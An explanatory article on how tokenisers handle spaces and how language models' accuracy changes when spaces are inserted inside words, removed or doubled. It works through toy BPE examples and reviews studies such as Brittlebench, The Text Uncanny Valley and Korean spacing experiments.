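# Robustness of language models to whitespace and token-boundary perturbations

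## What does a tokeniser do with a space?

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing with numbers. A smaller program, the tokeniser, turns text into those numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of values learned in training) for each number and computes everything else from those vectors, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokSuite*, a comparison of 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers.

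Most tokenisers use spaces to decide where a token may begin. One extra or missing space can therefore change several of the token IDs the model receives, even though a human reader would barely notice it. Research on whitespace robustness measures how much these changes affect the model's answers. It also covers prompts that end in the middle of a token and texts whose token boundaries shift while the characters stay the same, two problems that people often confuse with spacing errors.

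### Why models use pieces of words

Early neural translation systems had a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, which left out many words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found 56 compounds, 21 names and a handful of loanwords and derived forms. Most of these are made of familiar parts, even if the word itself is new. A vocabulary of single characters would cover all of them, but it makes every text much longer, which takes more computing time and increases the distance over which the model must carry information.

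Subword tokenisers compromise by giving each common word its own token and splitting rare words into several, so a vocabulary of fixed size can represent any text. To guarantee this for every script, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, built its vocabulary up from the 256 possible bytes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a base vocabulary of all Unicode characters would have needed over 130,000 entries before any longer tokens were added.

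Before looking for subwords, a tokeniser normally splits the text into rough pieces, usually at spaces. This step is called pre-tokenisation, and ordinary tokens may not cross the boundaries between pieces. Sennrich and colleagues gave efficiency as their reason, since the training program can work from a list of distinct words and their counts instead of the running text. Radford and colleagues found that their algorithm otherwise used vocabulary slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred tokens from mixing letters, digits and punctuation. They made an exception for the space, which may join the characters after it, because this shortened the token sequences considerably and split few additional words.

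In ordinary prose, a pre-token is one optional space followed by a run of letters, of digits or of punctuation marks, so "how are you?" becomes how, ␣are, ␣you and ?, where ␣ stands for a space. This rule also limits the length of tokens. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, found that even a vocabulary containing every word would average at most 4.68 bytes per token on their sample of text. Their tokeniser lifts the restriction late in training, so some of its tokens span several words.

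Because of the exception for spaces, the vocabulary holds both ␣cat, which includes a leading space, and cat, with different numbers and separate vectors. The first is used in the middle of a sentence, where the word follows a space, and the second at the start of a text or after an opening quotation mark. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of "to be or not to be", where the two occurrences of "to" are different tokens in cl100k, the vocabulary of GPT-4. Land and Meister also trained conventional tokenisers on six languages, and 18 to 39% of the vocabulary entries had a counterpart that differed only by a leading space.

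When a tokeniser attaches each space to the token after it, a word is one token that begins with a space, followed by any number of tokens that do not. Oh and Schuler (2024) use this definition in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, and it explains why a stray space matters so much. A space inside "cat" turns one word into two, and the tokeniser now encodes the second half with a token that begins with a space.

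### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression, and most current language models use some version of it. The training program starts with single characters or bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols inside the pre-tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose in advance, and outputs a list of the merges in the order it made them.

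Suppose a tiny training text yields these pre-tokens: the (12 times), ␣cat (5), cat at the start of a line (3), ␣at (3) and ␣c (1). The starting vocabulary is the six symbols ␣, t, h, e, a and c. Training runs as follows.

| Step | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 12 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 12 | the |
| 3 | a + t | 11 | at |
| 4 | c + at | 8 | cat |
| 5 | ␣ + cat | 5 | ␣cat |
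| 6 | ␣ + at | 3 | ␣at |
| 7 | ␣ + c | 1 | ␣c |

At step 1 the pair h + e is as frequent as the chosen pair, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it met first. At step 4 the pair ␣ + c still has a count of 6. Creating the token cat removes five of those six occurrences, so ␣c is merged last.

To encode a new text, the tokeniser cuts it into pre-tokens, splits each into characters and applies the merges in list order until no more can be applied. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial from fast.ai, points out that the order matters because later merges combine tokens that earlier ones produce.

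The text "the cat" has two pre-tokens, `the` and `␣cat`. Merges 1 and 2 join `t`, `h` and `e` into `the`. In `␣cat`, merge 3 joins `a` and `t` into `at`, merge 4 joins `c` and `at` into `cat`, and merge 5 joins `␣` and `cat` into `␣cat`. The result is [`the`, `␣cat`].

Adding a space inside the second word gives "the c at", which has three pre-tokens, the, ␣c and ␣at. Merge 4 cannot join c to at because they are in different pre-tokens. Merge 3 followed by merge 6 makes ␣at, merge 7 makes ␣c, and the result is [the, ␣c, ␣at]. The last token is the same as the one for the word "at", so the model has to infer from the context that these two letters were the end of "cat".

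If we delete the space instead, "thecat" is a single pre-token. Merges 1 to 4 produce the tokens "the" and "cat". No token in the toy vocabulary joins them, so the result is [the, cat].

The token-edit distance measures such changes as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Two edits that each change one character of the text can have different distances. Adding a space inside "cat" turns [the, ␣cat] into [the, ␣c, ␣at], a distance of 2, because ␣c replaces ␣cat and ␣at is inserted. Removing the space before "cat" turns [the, ␣cat] into [the, cat], a distance of 1, because cat replaces ␣cat.

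This distance is a crude measure of damage. Replacing ␣cat with cat counts as much as replacing it with ␣dog, although the vectors for ␣cat and cat may well be similar. The distance also depends on how the vocabulary happened to be built. BPE could have built ␣cat by merging ␣ with c and then ␣c with at, without making a bare cat token. "thecat" would then have been tokenised as [the, c, at], at distance 2. Such cases are common in real vocabularies. Land and Meister counted 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token in one form and two or more in the other. Their example is "together", which may be a single token after a space and the two tokens to and gether otherwise.

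### Other algorithms and other marks

The two main alternatives to BPE are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses the merges that most raise the likelihood of the training text. It encodes a word by repeatedly taking the longest matching piece from the left, a procedure that *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) sets out formally. Unigram, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, starts with many more candidate pieces than it will keep and removes those whose loss reduces the likelihood least. Its best segmentation of a text is the one whose token probabilities have the highest product.

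Tokenisers also differ in how they record spaces. BERT's WordPiece discards them and puts ## before any piece that continues a word, so "thecat" might become [the, ##cat]. Extra spaces between words therefore leave no trace in BERT's input. Unigram tokenisers usually run inside SentencePiece (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), which treats the space as an ordinary symbol, written ▁, and can therefore restore the original text from the tokens. A token such as ▁cat has much the same effect as ␣cat.

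The original BPE of Sennrich and colleagues instead marked the ends of words. In *Lost in Space Marking*, Jacobs and Pinter (2022) surveyed a dozen models and found no consensus and no theory behind the choices. If the space between "the" and "cat" is deleted, the token for "cat" changes when the tokeniser marks the starts of words, and the token for "the" changes when it marks the ends. GPT-2 by default puts no space before the first word of a text, so that word gets the same form as a piece from the middle of a word.

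### The kinds of edit

The toy vocabulary is enough to illustrate the edits studied in the literature. The table applies GPT-2's rule for spaces and gives each distance from [the, ␣cat].

| Edit | Text | Tokens | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-word insertion | the␣c␣at | the, ␣c, ␣at | 2 |
| Space deletion | thecat | the, cat | 1 |
| Inter-word spacing change | the␣␣cat | the, ␣, ␣cat | 1 |
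| Space at the end of a prompt | the␣cat␣ | the, ␣cat, ␣ | 1 |
| Moved token boundary | the␣cat | the, ␣c, at | 2 |

Intra-word insertion of spaces is the typical fault of machine-read documents. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists text recognition from scans, PDF extraction and copying from web pages among its sources, and gives "int er nation al" as an example. A PDF file often records the position of each character but no spaces. The extraction program then has to infer spaces from the width of the gaps, and can split a word whose letters are set far apart. An attacker can also add such spaces on purpose, to try to stop a filter from detecting a word that people can still read easily.

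Space deletion has the same mechanical cause, a gap that was too narrow, and is also a common typing error. The two faults can occur together. Altıntaş and colleagues report a misspaced form of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), which multilingual BERT's tokeniser split into gün, ##s, ay, ##ısı. The ## marks suggest that the space had moved one letter to the right. Llama 3.2's tokeniser split the same text into gü, ns, ay, ısı. Here too, one of the fragments is a word, "ay", which means "moon" or "month" in Turkish.

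An inter-word spacing change adds whitespace where there is already a space. Tables, justified columns, program code and double spaces after a full stop all produce it. Every word stays whole, and the pre-tokeniser determines how much the model's input changes. GPT-2's pattern splits a run of spaces before the last space, so that it can join the next word as usual. The word keeps its normal token, and each extra space becomes a separate token. GPT-4's vocabulary has tokens for runs of spaces (the first merge in its list joins two), so a long gap takes fewer tokens, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* shows on a piece of Python code.

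*Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes another design, for a model of the Nordic languages, whose vocabulary has a single token for each run length from 2 to 24 spaces. The pre-tokeniser that Land and Meister use keeps a run of two or more spaces separate from the next word. "the␣␣cat" would then end in the token "cat" with no leading space, so adding a second space to "the␣cat" would change the word's token without changing the word.

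A space at the end of a prompt is usually accidental and comes from a template, such as one that ends with "Answer:" and a space. The model would normally produce that space as part of its next token, such as ␣cat after "the". If the prompt already ends with a space, the most natural next token would add a second one.

Moving a token boundary does not change the text. The tokeniser produces one sequence for a given text, its canonical tokenisation, but other sequences spell the same characters. The 13 tokens of the toy vocabulary can spell "the" in 3 ways (the; th, e; t, h, e) and "␣cat" in 6 ways, so "the cat" has 18 possible sequences, 17 of them non-canonical. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives an example from a real vocabulary, in which "unbelievable" can be either the single token 66917 or the sequence 602, 8145, 179086 (un, bel, ievable).

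Typing cannot produce a non-canonical token sequence, because typed text always passes through the tokeniser. A program has to feed token numbers to the model directly. An attacker with that access can do this, and Unigram training does it when it samples varied segmentations to make a model more robust. Models also sometimes output non-canonical sequences. The last two rows, [the, ␣c, ␣at] and [the, ␣c, at], both split "cat" and are equally far from the original, but only the first comes from text with a spacing error. An experiment that reports only token changes therefore cannot separate the effect of a spacing error from the effect of an unfamiliar segmentation.

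### Random edits, chosen edits and two measures of robustness

To imitate noise, Tong and colleagues insert spaces into words at random. Each position between two adjacent characters is a slot, and each slot receives a space with the same probability p. They define the fragmentation rate as the number of inserted spaces divided by the number of slots. "Cat" has two slots, so "c at" has a rate of one half. Long words are more likely to be split. At p = 0.1, "cat" stays intact with probability 0.9², or 81%, while "international", with its 12 slots, stays intact with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. For comparison, they also ran a version that inserts a space only after a word's first character, again with probability p. This version splits a word at most once, whatever its length, so results from the two procedures are not directly comparable at equal p.

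The usual measure for random edits is the drop in accuracy against clean text. Some papers give it in percentage points. Altıntaş and colleagues divide it by the clean accuracy, so that weaker and stronger models are easier to compare:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy after the edit) ÷ clean accuracy

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the edit and 72 after it has lost 8 points, a relative drop of 0.10. This is a net figure, because edits also turn some wrong answers into right ones. The drop can even be negative, as in *TokSuite*, where the model with the TokenMonster tokeniser scored −0.07 on changes of word form outside English. Guessing also limits the drop. On a test with four options, a model with 80% clean accuracy that falls to pure chance shows a relative drop of about 0.69, and a model that starts near chance has very little room to drop. Altıntaş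 and colleagues therefore selected easy questions, each of which more than 70% of their models answered correctly in its clean form.

In an attack, a person or a search program tries the space in different positions and keeps one that makes the model fail. The measure is the attack success rate, usually the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attacker finds an edit that produces a wrong answer. When the attacker is trying to get harmful requests answered, it is the share of those requests that the model complies with.

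The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a random space flips any correct answer with probability 0.1, independently each time. One edit per question then flips about a tenth of the correct answers, while an attacker who may try 20 edits on each question succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On real inputs the flips are not independent, and if the same few questions fail under every edit, 20 attempts succeed no more often than one. The true success rate for 20 attempts lies somewhere between 10 and 88%, and only an experiment that searches for the worst edit can find it. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

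## What happens when spaces are inserted inside words?

Models have some trouble with words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, even when the text has no stray spaces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which is split into ␣O, str, ich and es, and reports that models generally did better on inputs in which every word was a single token. Inserting a space inside a word also makes the second fragment look like a new word.

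At a model's input, before any layer has combined a token with its neighbours, the vectors of a word's fragments are a poor substitute for the vector of the whole word. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) added the vectors for "assign" and "ment" and compared the sum with the vector for "assignment". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.21. For "im" plus "port" against "import", it was 0.13. These low values show that the later layers have a lot to do to recover the word from its fragments, but they don't measure how well the layers do it.

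The same paper includes an early test of noisy text on Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo. The noise program added, deleted or replaced characters, each with a probability of 10%. It ignored word boundaries, so it could change letters, punctuation and spaces. In one printed example, "number n" became "numberwn" because a letter had replaced the space. Every model lost accuracy, whatever its size, and the losses were larger than when Chai and colleagues shuffled letters inside words and left every space in place. The changes to spaces may have contributed to the larger losses, but their effect can't be isolated because the noise also added and removed letters and there is no separate score for spaces.

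### A space in every third word

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, reports a separate score for split words. Its program inserted a space inside each word with probability 0.3. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Clean (%) | Words split (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
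|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 76.74 | 1.90 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 70.42 | 3.55 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 81.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 78.04 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 74.07 | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 64.03 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 62.06 | 2.61 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 37.20 | 6.28 | 0.14 |

Most of these losses are small. The smallest Llama model lost the most, but size and general ability do not explain the whole pattern, since Qwen3 8B lost far less than GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning). Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so a difference of half a point may be chance. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 32B scored 1.11 points higher on the split text than on the clean text.

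Code generation suffered much more. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.56% to 1.83% under the benchmark's word-level edits, which include typos and dropped words as well as splits. Qwen3 32B fell from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models had copied damaged text from the prompt into their programs, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic of that line is intact, but the extra spaces make it invalid code. The harm from a split word therefore depends partly on whether the model has to reproduce the word or only understand it.

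This test covers only light damage. A five-letter word has four slots where a space could go, so inserting one space into 30% of such words fills about 7.5% of the slots.

### From clean text to separate letters

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong and colleagues tested eleven fragmentation rates, from 0 (clean text) to 1 (a space between all letters) in steps of 0.1. The rate is the number of inserted spaces divided by the number of slots between letters, so "Int er nation al", with three inserted spaces in 12 slots, has a rate of 0.25. In long documents, the rate is almost equal to p, the probability of inserting a space in each slot.

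The original spaces between words stay as they were, so at an insertion rate of 1, "the cat" becomes "t h e c a t", with nothing to mark where one word ends and the next begins. For five-letter words, a rate of 0.25 produces as many false spaces as real ones, and a rate of 1 produces four times as many. One would expect a model to do worse as the rate increases.

The documents came from three domains, with 100 documents in each:

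- commercial contracts from CUAD-QA, a legal dataset
- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to program code and contain long unspaced names such as getUserByEmailAndPassword
- grade-school maths problems with their solutions, from the GSM8K dataset, joined 80 to a document.

In the main task, absence detection, the prompt contains a document and a second copy from which a program has deleted 10% of the lines. The model must list the missing lines. Fu and colleagues devised this task in 2025 and found that models scored only about 70% on it even with clean text. In the second task, insertion detection, the second copy has extra lines, and the model must list those. Both copies have spaces inserted inside words. The program chooses which lines to delete independently of where the spaces go, and it deletes the same lines at every level of fragmentation.

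The score for both tasks is Micro-F1, which counts correct lines (hits), wrongly listed lines (false alarms) and overlooked lines (misses):

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A listed line counts as a hit only if it exactly matches a missing line, ignoring capitalization. If ten lines are missing and the model lists eight, six of them correctly, it has 6 hits, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, so F1 is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67.

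The eight model variants, all from 2024 or 2025, were DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-Fast, Qwen3-Plus, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and two versions each of Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, one standard and one with a "thinking" mode that reasons at length before answering.

### The U-shaped curve

For Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, absence detection worsened as spaces were added, was poorest at moderate insertion rates, and partly recovered as the text approached fully separated letters. Tong and colleagues named this curve after the "uncanny valley" in robotics, the idea that people feel less at ease with a robot that looks almost human than with one that plainly does not. The curve had the same shape when they repeated the runs with three different random placements of the spaces.

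The curve varied with the domain and the task, as the table shows for these three models.

| Domain | Absence detection | Insertion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | U-shape in all three models | Mild ups and downs |
| GitHub pull requests | A rise at low rates, then a U-shape | Scores near the maximum, no U-shape |
| Maths problems | U-shape, usually deeper than for contracts | U-shape in Claude 4.5 Haiku; the others largely stable |

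GPT-5.2 had the flattest curves and, in most settings, the highest scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the deepest valley in absence detection, and it reached its low point at a higher fragmentation rate than the other two models. The paper presents nearly all of these results as graphs. It gives numbers for only one curve, Claude's on maths insertion, where F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then recovered.

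The U-shape is a solid finding for absence detection. The second column of results, on insertion detection, is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the U-shape as consistent for all three models on both tasks, but the appendix reports no U-shape for code in insertion detection and only one clear case for maths.

The other three models did not follow the pattern on contracts. Grok-4.1-Fast declined more or less steadily, and Qwen3-Plus was erratic and poor throughout. DeepSeek-V3 scored badly and produced many invalid outputs. At a rate of 1 it almost stopped working, and Tong and colleagues suspect that a content filter was reacting to the strange text. They report the U-shape in "three of eight model families", but the eight variants belong to six families, so it appears in three of six. It appears in five of the eight variants, at least on contracts, because both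 thinking versions kept it there.

### Two ways of processing text

Loss of information alone would not explain why scores recover as more spaces are inserted. Tong and colleagues propose that models process text in two ways, using whole words when the text is nearly clean and patterns of characters when every letter stands alone. On this account, neither way suits the text in between, where some words are whole, some have one break and others are in pieces.

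*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes how models can rebuild representations of words from single characters in their inner layers, which independently supports the character-level regime. It is harder to establish whether a model switches between two regimes and whether the switch causes the valley. Tong and colleagues had access only to the models' outputs and acknowledge that their evidence about the mechanism is indirect. They derived three predictions: worked examples in the prompt should not help, regular breaks should do less harm than irregular ones, and the mixture of tokens should be most varied near the low point of the scores.

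### Extra space between words

One control tested whether extra whitespace between words also produces the U-shaped curve. The program left every word whole and randomly replaced single spaces between words with two spaces, or with a space and a tab. Scores hardly changed and showed no U-shape, so the damage comes from breaking words.

Tran (2026) reports a similar result on short questions with *perturber*, a library of text edits from IBM. Doubling some of the spaces between words lowered scores by an average of 0.34 percentage points on 1,172 science questions. The library can also insert a space inside a word, but the paper gives no score for that edit.

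A result in *Brittlebench* seems to contradict this. Inserting random runs of one to ten spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points, more than three times as much as splitting words did. The main text describes these runs as lying between words, but the table of settings gives a probability of 0.1 of adding a run "after a given character". If the table is right, many of the runs broke words, so the test resembles a fragmentation rate of 0.1 with wider gaps and the results don't conflict.

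### A space after the first letter only

To test the role of irregularity, Tong and colleagues used their version that breaks words only after the first letter, as in "i nternational". The U-shape became much weaker on contracts and maths. Gemini 3.0 Flash's performance fell and then levelled off. GPT-5.2's did the same on maths but showed no clear trend on contracts, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's still recovered a little at high p. Tong and colleagues conclude that the U-shape depends on how the text is broken up rather than how much.

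The control cannot separate the two factors, because allowing at most one space per word also changes the amount of fragmentation. One space fills one of the four gaps between letters in a five-letter word, so a text of such words has a fragmentation rate of at most 0.25. For "international", which has twelve gaps, the maximum is about 0.08. The control therefore does not cover most of the range tested in the main experiment, including the upper end, where the recovery occurred.

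A second difficulty is that Gemini's scores did not recover as p approached 1. They should have if irregularity alone caused the loss, because the pattern is least predictable at p = 0.5, where half the words are broken, and perfectly regular at p = 1, where every word has its break in the same place. Tong and colleagues answer that one space per word leaves too much of the word intact for the model to switch to character-level processing. That may be true, but with this addition the hypothesis could have explained either a recovery or a plateau. A fairer test would compare a space after every fourth letter with the same number of spaces at random positions. Tong and colleagues' code can place the space at other fixed positions, but they have not yet evaluated those variants systematically.

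On GitHub pull requests, all three models improved steadily as p rose. The authors attribute this to spaces breaking long names into shorter, more readable units. This could account for the rise at low rates in the main experiment, where a name of 25 letters receives two or three spaces on average at a rate of 0.1. The explanation fits the first-letter control badly. There, getUserByEmailAndPassword becomes "g etUserByEmailAndPassword", and it is unclear why making the long part one letter shorter should help.

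A study of a different kind of noise gives better evidence that irregularity matters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible Unicode character after every character of GSM8K problems, as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Like a space, such a character breaks up a word's tokens. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 67.1% of the problems when the inserted characters were all the same kind, but 2.2% when they were drawn at random from 256 kinds. Because the kind of character varied and its position did not, the comparison with spaces is only an analogy.

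### Worked examples and reasoning

Tong and colleagues next tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on contracts, with three solved examples of fragmented text at the start of the prompt. The valley kept its shape and position, and scores fell in several conditions. They infer that the bottleneck lies below the level that prompting can reach.

With invisible characters, Zhuo and colleagues found that one worked example raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without its thinking mode from 43.4% to 78.8%, compared with 94.1% on clean text. A plain instruction to remove the noise raised it to 66.0%. Tong and colleagues' examples did not help, and the type of example probably explains much of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues' example showed the noisy problem being rewritten as clean text before the solution began. In Tong and colleagues' examples, the answer comes directly after the documents as a line that is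 still fragmented, and the prompt asks for the missing lines and "nothing else". The models were therefore neither shown a repair nor allowed to write one out. Whether asking them to repair the text first would remove the valley is an open question.

Thinking mode lets a model do more computation before it answers. On contracts, it raised GPT-5.2's scores at all fragmentation rates, although they still dipped at intermediate rates. It did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions and sometimes lowered its scores. Two models on one domain are too few to support a general rule, but the GPT-5.2 result shows that extra computation can recover part of the performance lost to inserted spaces.

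### Token entropy

The third prediction concerned the tokens themselves. Shannon entropy measures how varied the tokens of a document are:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the document's tokens that are t, and the sum runs over all the different tokens. If a document used 500 tokens equally often, H would be log₂ 500, or about 9 bits; with only 26, it would be 4.7 bits. A few inserted spaces raise the entropy because the same word appears whole in some places and in various fragments in others, but the entropy is low when nearly every token is a single letter.

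In all three domains, entropy rose and then fell as fragmentation increased, while the scores did roughly the opposite. Entropy peaked at a lower fragmentation rate than the one where scores were lowest, although the two points had been predicted to lie in the same region. Tong and colleagues interpret the gap as the range where word-level processing has already failed but character-level processing is not yet stable. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nothing else in the study tests it.

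The entropy values were computed with cl100k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4, which is not among the models tested. Gemini and Claude have their own vocabularies, so the peak may lie elsewhere for them, and the gap may be wider or narrower than it looks. Entropy also does not depend on token order, so a document with all the damage in its second half can have the same value as one with the damage spread evenly.

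Finally, the entropy calculation depends only on the texts, so it gives the same curve for every model. It cannot explain why Claude's low point lies further to the right than the other models', or why Grok-4.1-Fast did not recover at all on the same contracts. Entropy describes the input well enough, but the cause of the valley must also involve something that differs between models.

### Reading, matching and copying

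To detect absences, a model must read the fragmented lines, match them across two long copies, and write out the missing ones exactly. A failure at any of these stages lowers the score. To separate reading from matching and copying, Tong and colleagues gave the same three models 500 single GSM8K problems at all eleven levels. Each problem had a one-number answer. They turned thinking mode off and prompted the models for a step-by-step solution.

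Gemini 3.0 Flash again showed a pronounced U-shape, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored near the maximum throughout. Scores that high can mask small losses, but these two models could evidently still understand a short text at the fragmentation rates where their absence detection was worst. The claim that neither regime is effective in the valley is therefore too strong for them. They have difficulty when they compare long documents or copy from them.

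Tong and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because a single problem is short and needs no comparison between documents. The experiments with invisible characters support the idea that length matters. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant passage before each problem, the score of Qwen3-30B without thinking mode fell from 43.4% to 5.2% under noise. On clean text, the same passage lowered the score by less than one point.

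A third reason may be that step-by-step answers let a model restate the problem in clean words before it calculates. Qwen3-30B did this unprompted in 67.3% of its answers to noisy problems. It solved about half of the problems it restated and a third of the others.

Exact matching could produce a U-shape by itself through copying errors, which deserve more attention than the paper gives them. In the printed example, the expected answer is a fragmented line with its spaces in the original positions. These positions follow a simple rule at a rate of 0 or 1, but at 0.5 each slot has an even chance of containing a space, so a line with 40 slots has 2⁴⁰ possible spacings, of which one is correct. A model that copies each slot correctly 99% of the time would reproduce only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of such lines without a mistake, even if it had found every missing line.

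Tong and colleagues state that scores fell mostly because of real detection failures, not formatting errors. They give no count of formatting errors to support this, and they do not describe any step that ignores spaces when comparing lines.

Their other results partly answer the objection. Insertion detection also requires models to copy fragmented lines exactly, and the inserted lines were similar in length to those in the documents. On maths, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 remained largely stable at insertion detection while their absence detection dipped. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the whole valley for these two models, and Gemini's results on single problems, which require no copying, rule it out for that model.

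Claude 4.5 Haiku differed in that it understood single maths problems at every level, but its F1 for inserted maths lines fell by about 0.20 in the middle of the range. Copying errors could explain this drop, but so could failures to match the lines. Rescoring the existing outputs with all spaces removed would show which was responsible.

### How far the finding extends

The tests cover two comparison tasks and one type of maths problem. Tong and colleagues list question answering, summarisation and code generation among the tasks they have not tried. *Brittlebench* tests multiple-choice questions, but only with light fragmentation, so its results could not have shown a recovery.

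A related result suggests that the U-shape is not a general response to broken words. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and splits only its tokens. Three open models mostly lost less accuracy from random splits than from letter-by-letter splits, whereas a U-shape would require the opposite. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.6 points with random splits and 24.0 with single letters. The experiment adds no spaces and involves no comparison of documents, so it does not contradict the curves for absence detection, but it does limit how far the two-regime account can be extended.

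*The Text Uncanny Valley* warns that moderate fragmentation, which it describes as typical of text recognition, is more dangerous than extreme fragmentation. The study measured no real scans, so it is unknown where a typical scanned contract would fall on its fragmentation scale. Scans also contain wrong, missing and merged characters, which the experiment did not include.

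## What happens when spaces between words are removed or added?

Deleting the space between two words keeps each word's letters together, unlike inserting a space inside a word, but the tokeniser may then create tokens that span the two words. The second word also loses its leading-space token, the form in which it mostly appeared during training.

*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), a study of program code, gives an example from a real tokeniser. With a space after the dot, ". factorial" becomes [., ␣factorial]. Without the space, ".factorial" becomes [.factor, ial], where the dot has merged with the first six letters of the word and the last three form a separate token. Deleting the space changes both tokens, which is a token-edit distance of 2.

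Ordinary words that run together can merge in the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues report a misspaced form of "gün sayısı" in which the space between the two words is missing. Llama 3.2's token "ns" then combines the last letter of the first word with the first letter of the second.

The damage depends on which words are joined. The toy vocabulary split "thecat" into "the" and "cat", and a model could probably handle that. But if "no table" loses its space, it becomes "notable", a common word with a different meaning, and only the context shows the error.

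### Tests on run-together text

There is little direct evidence on how missing spaces affect language models in English, so how much accuracy a current model loses is largely unknown. Tran's library of text edits includes one that deletes the space between two words, but Tran doesn't report any model's accuracy on it. Text recognition can merge words as well as split them, but Tong and colleagues only inserted spaces in their benchmark. They knew of no earlier benchmark for this kind of spacing error.

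The best evidence comes from Korean, which puts spaces between units called eojeol, roughly equivalent to words. *Towards standardizing Korean Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) reports that spacing errors make up more than half of the errors in native speakers' text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that they made up 50.1% of 729,755 errors from keyboard and voice input, and 43.5% of the errors from keyboard input alone.

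Lee and Lee deleted 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the spaces in 35,030 Korean exam questions, so that a phrase such as 한국 사회 ("Korean society") became 한국사회. They left the four answer options untouched. They repeated the test on 8,011 maths problems that require a written solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the figures for deleted spaces averaged over the five deletion rates.

| Model | Exams, clean | Exams, spaces deleted | Maths, clean | Maths, spaces deleted |
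|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 41.7 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5 | 49.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 50.4 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

No model lost more than 0.8 points, and exam scores stayed close to those on clean text even with a quarter of the spaces deleted. Swapping letters within syllables lowered the same models' exam scores by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, also lost less from deleted spaces than from errors inside syllables.

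However, the program removed few spaces. It rounded the number of deletions down, with a minimum of one, so a question with nine spaces lost one space at the four lower levels and two at the highest. The comparison with letter errors is also uneven, because Lee and Lee counted those as a percentage of syllables. At the 25% level, a question with 30 syllables and nine spaces would receive seven letter errors but only two deletions. The experiment shows that these models tolerate a few missing spaces, but it doesn't show how they would handle text with none.

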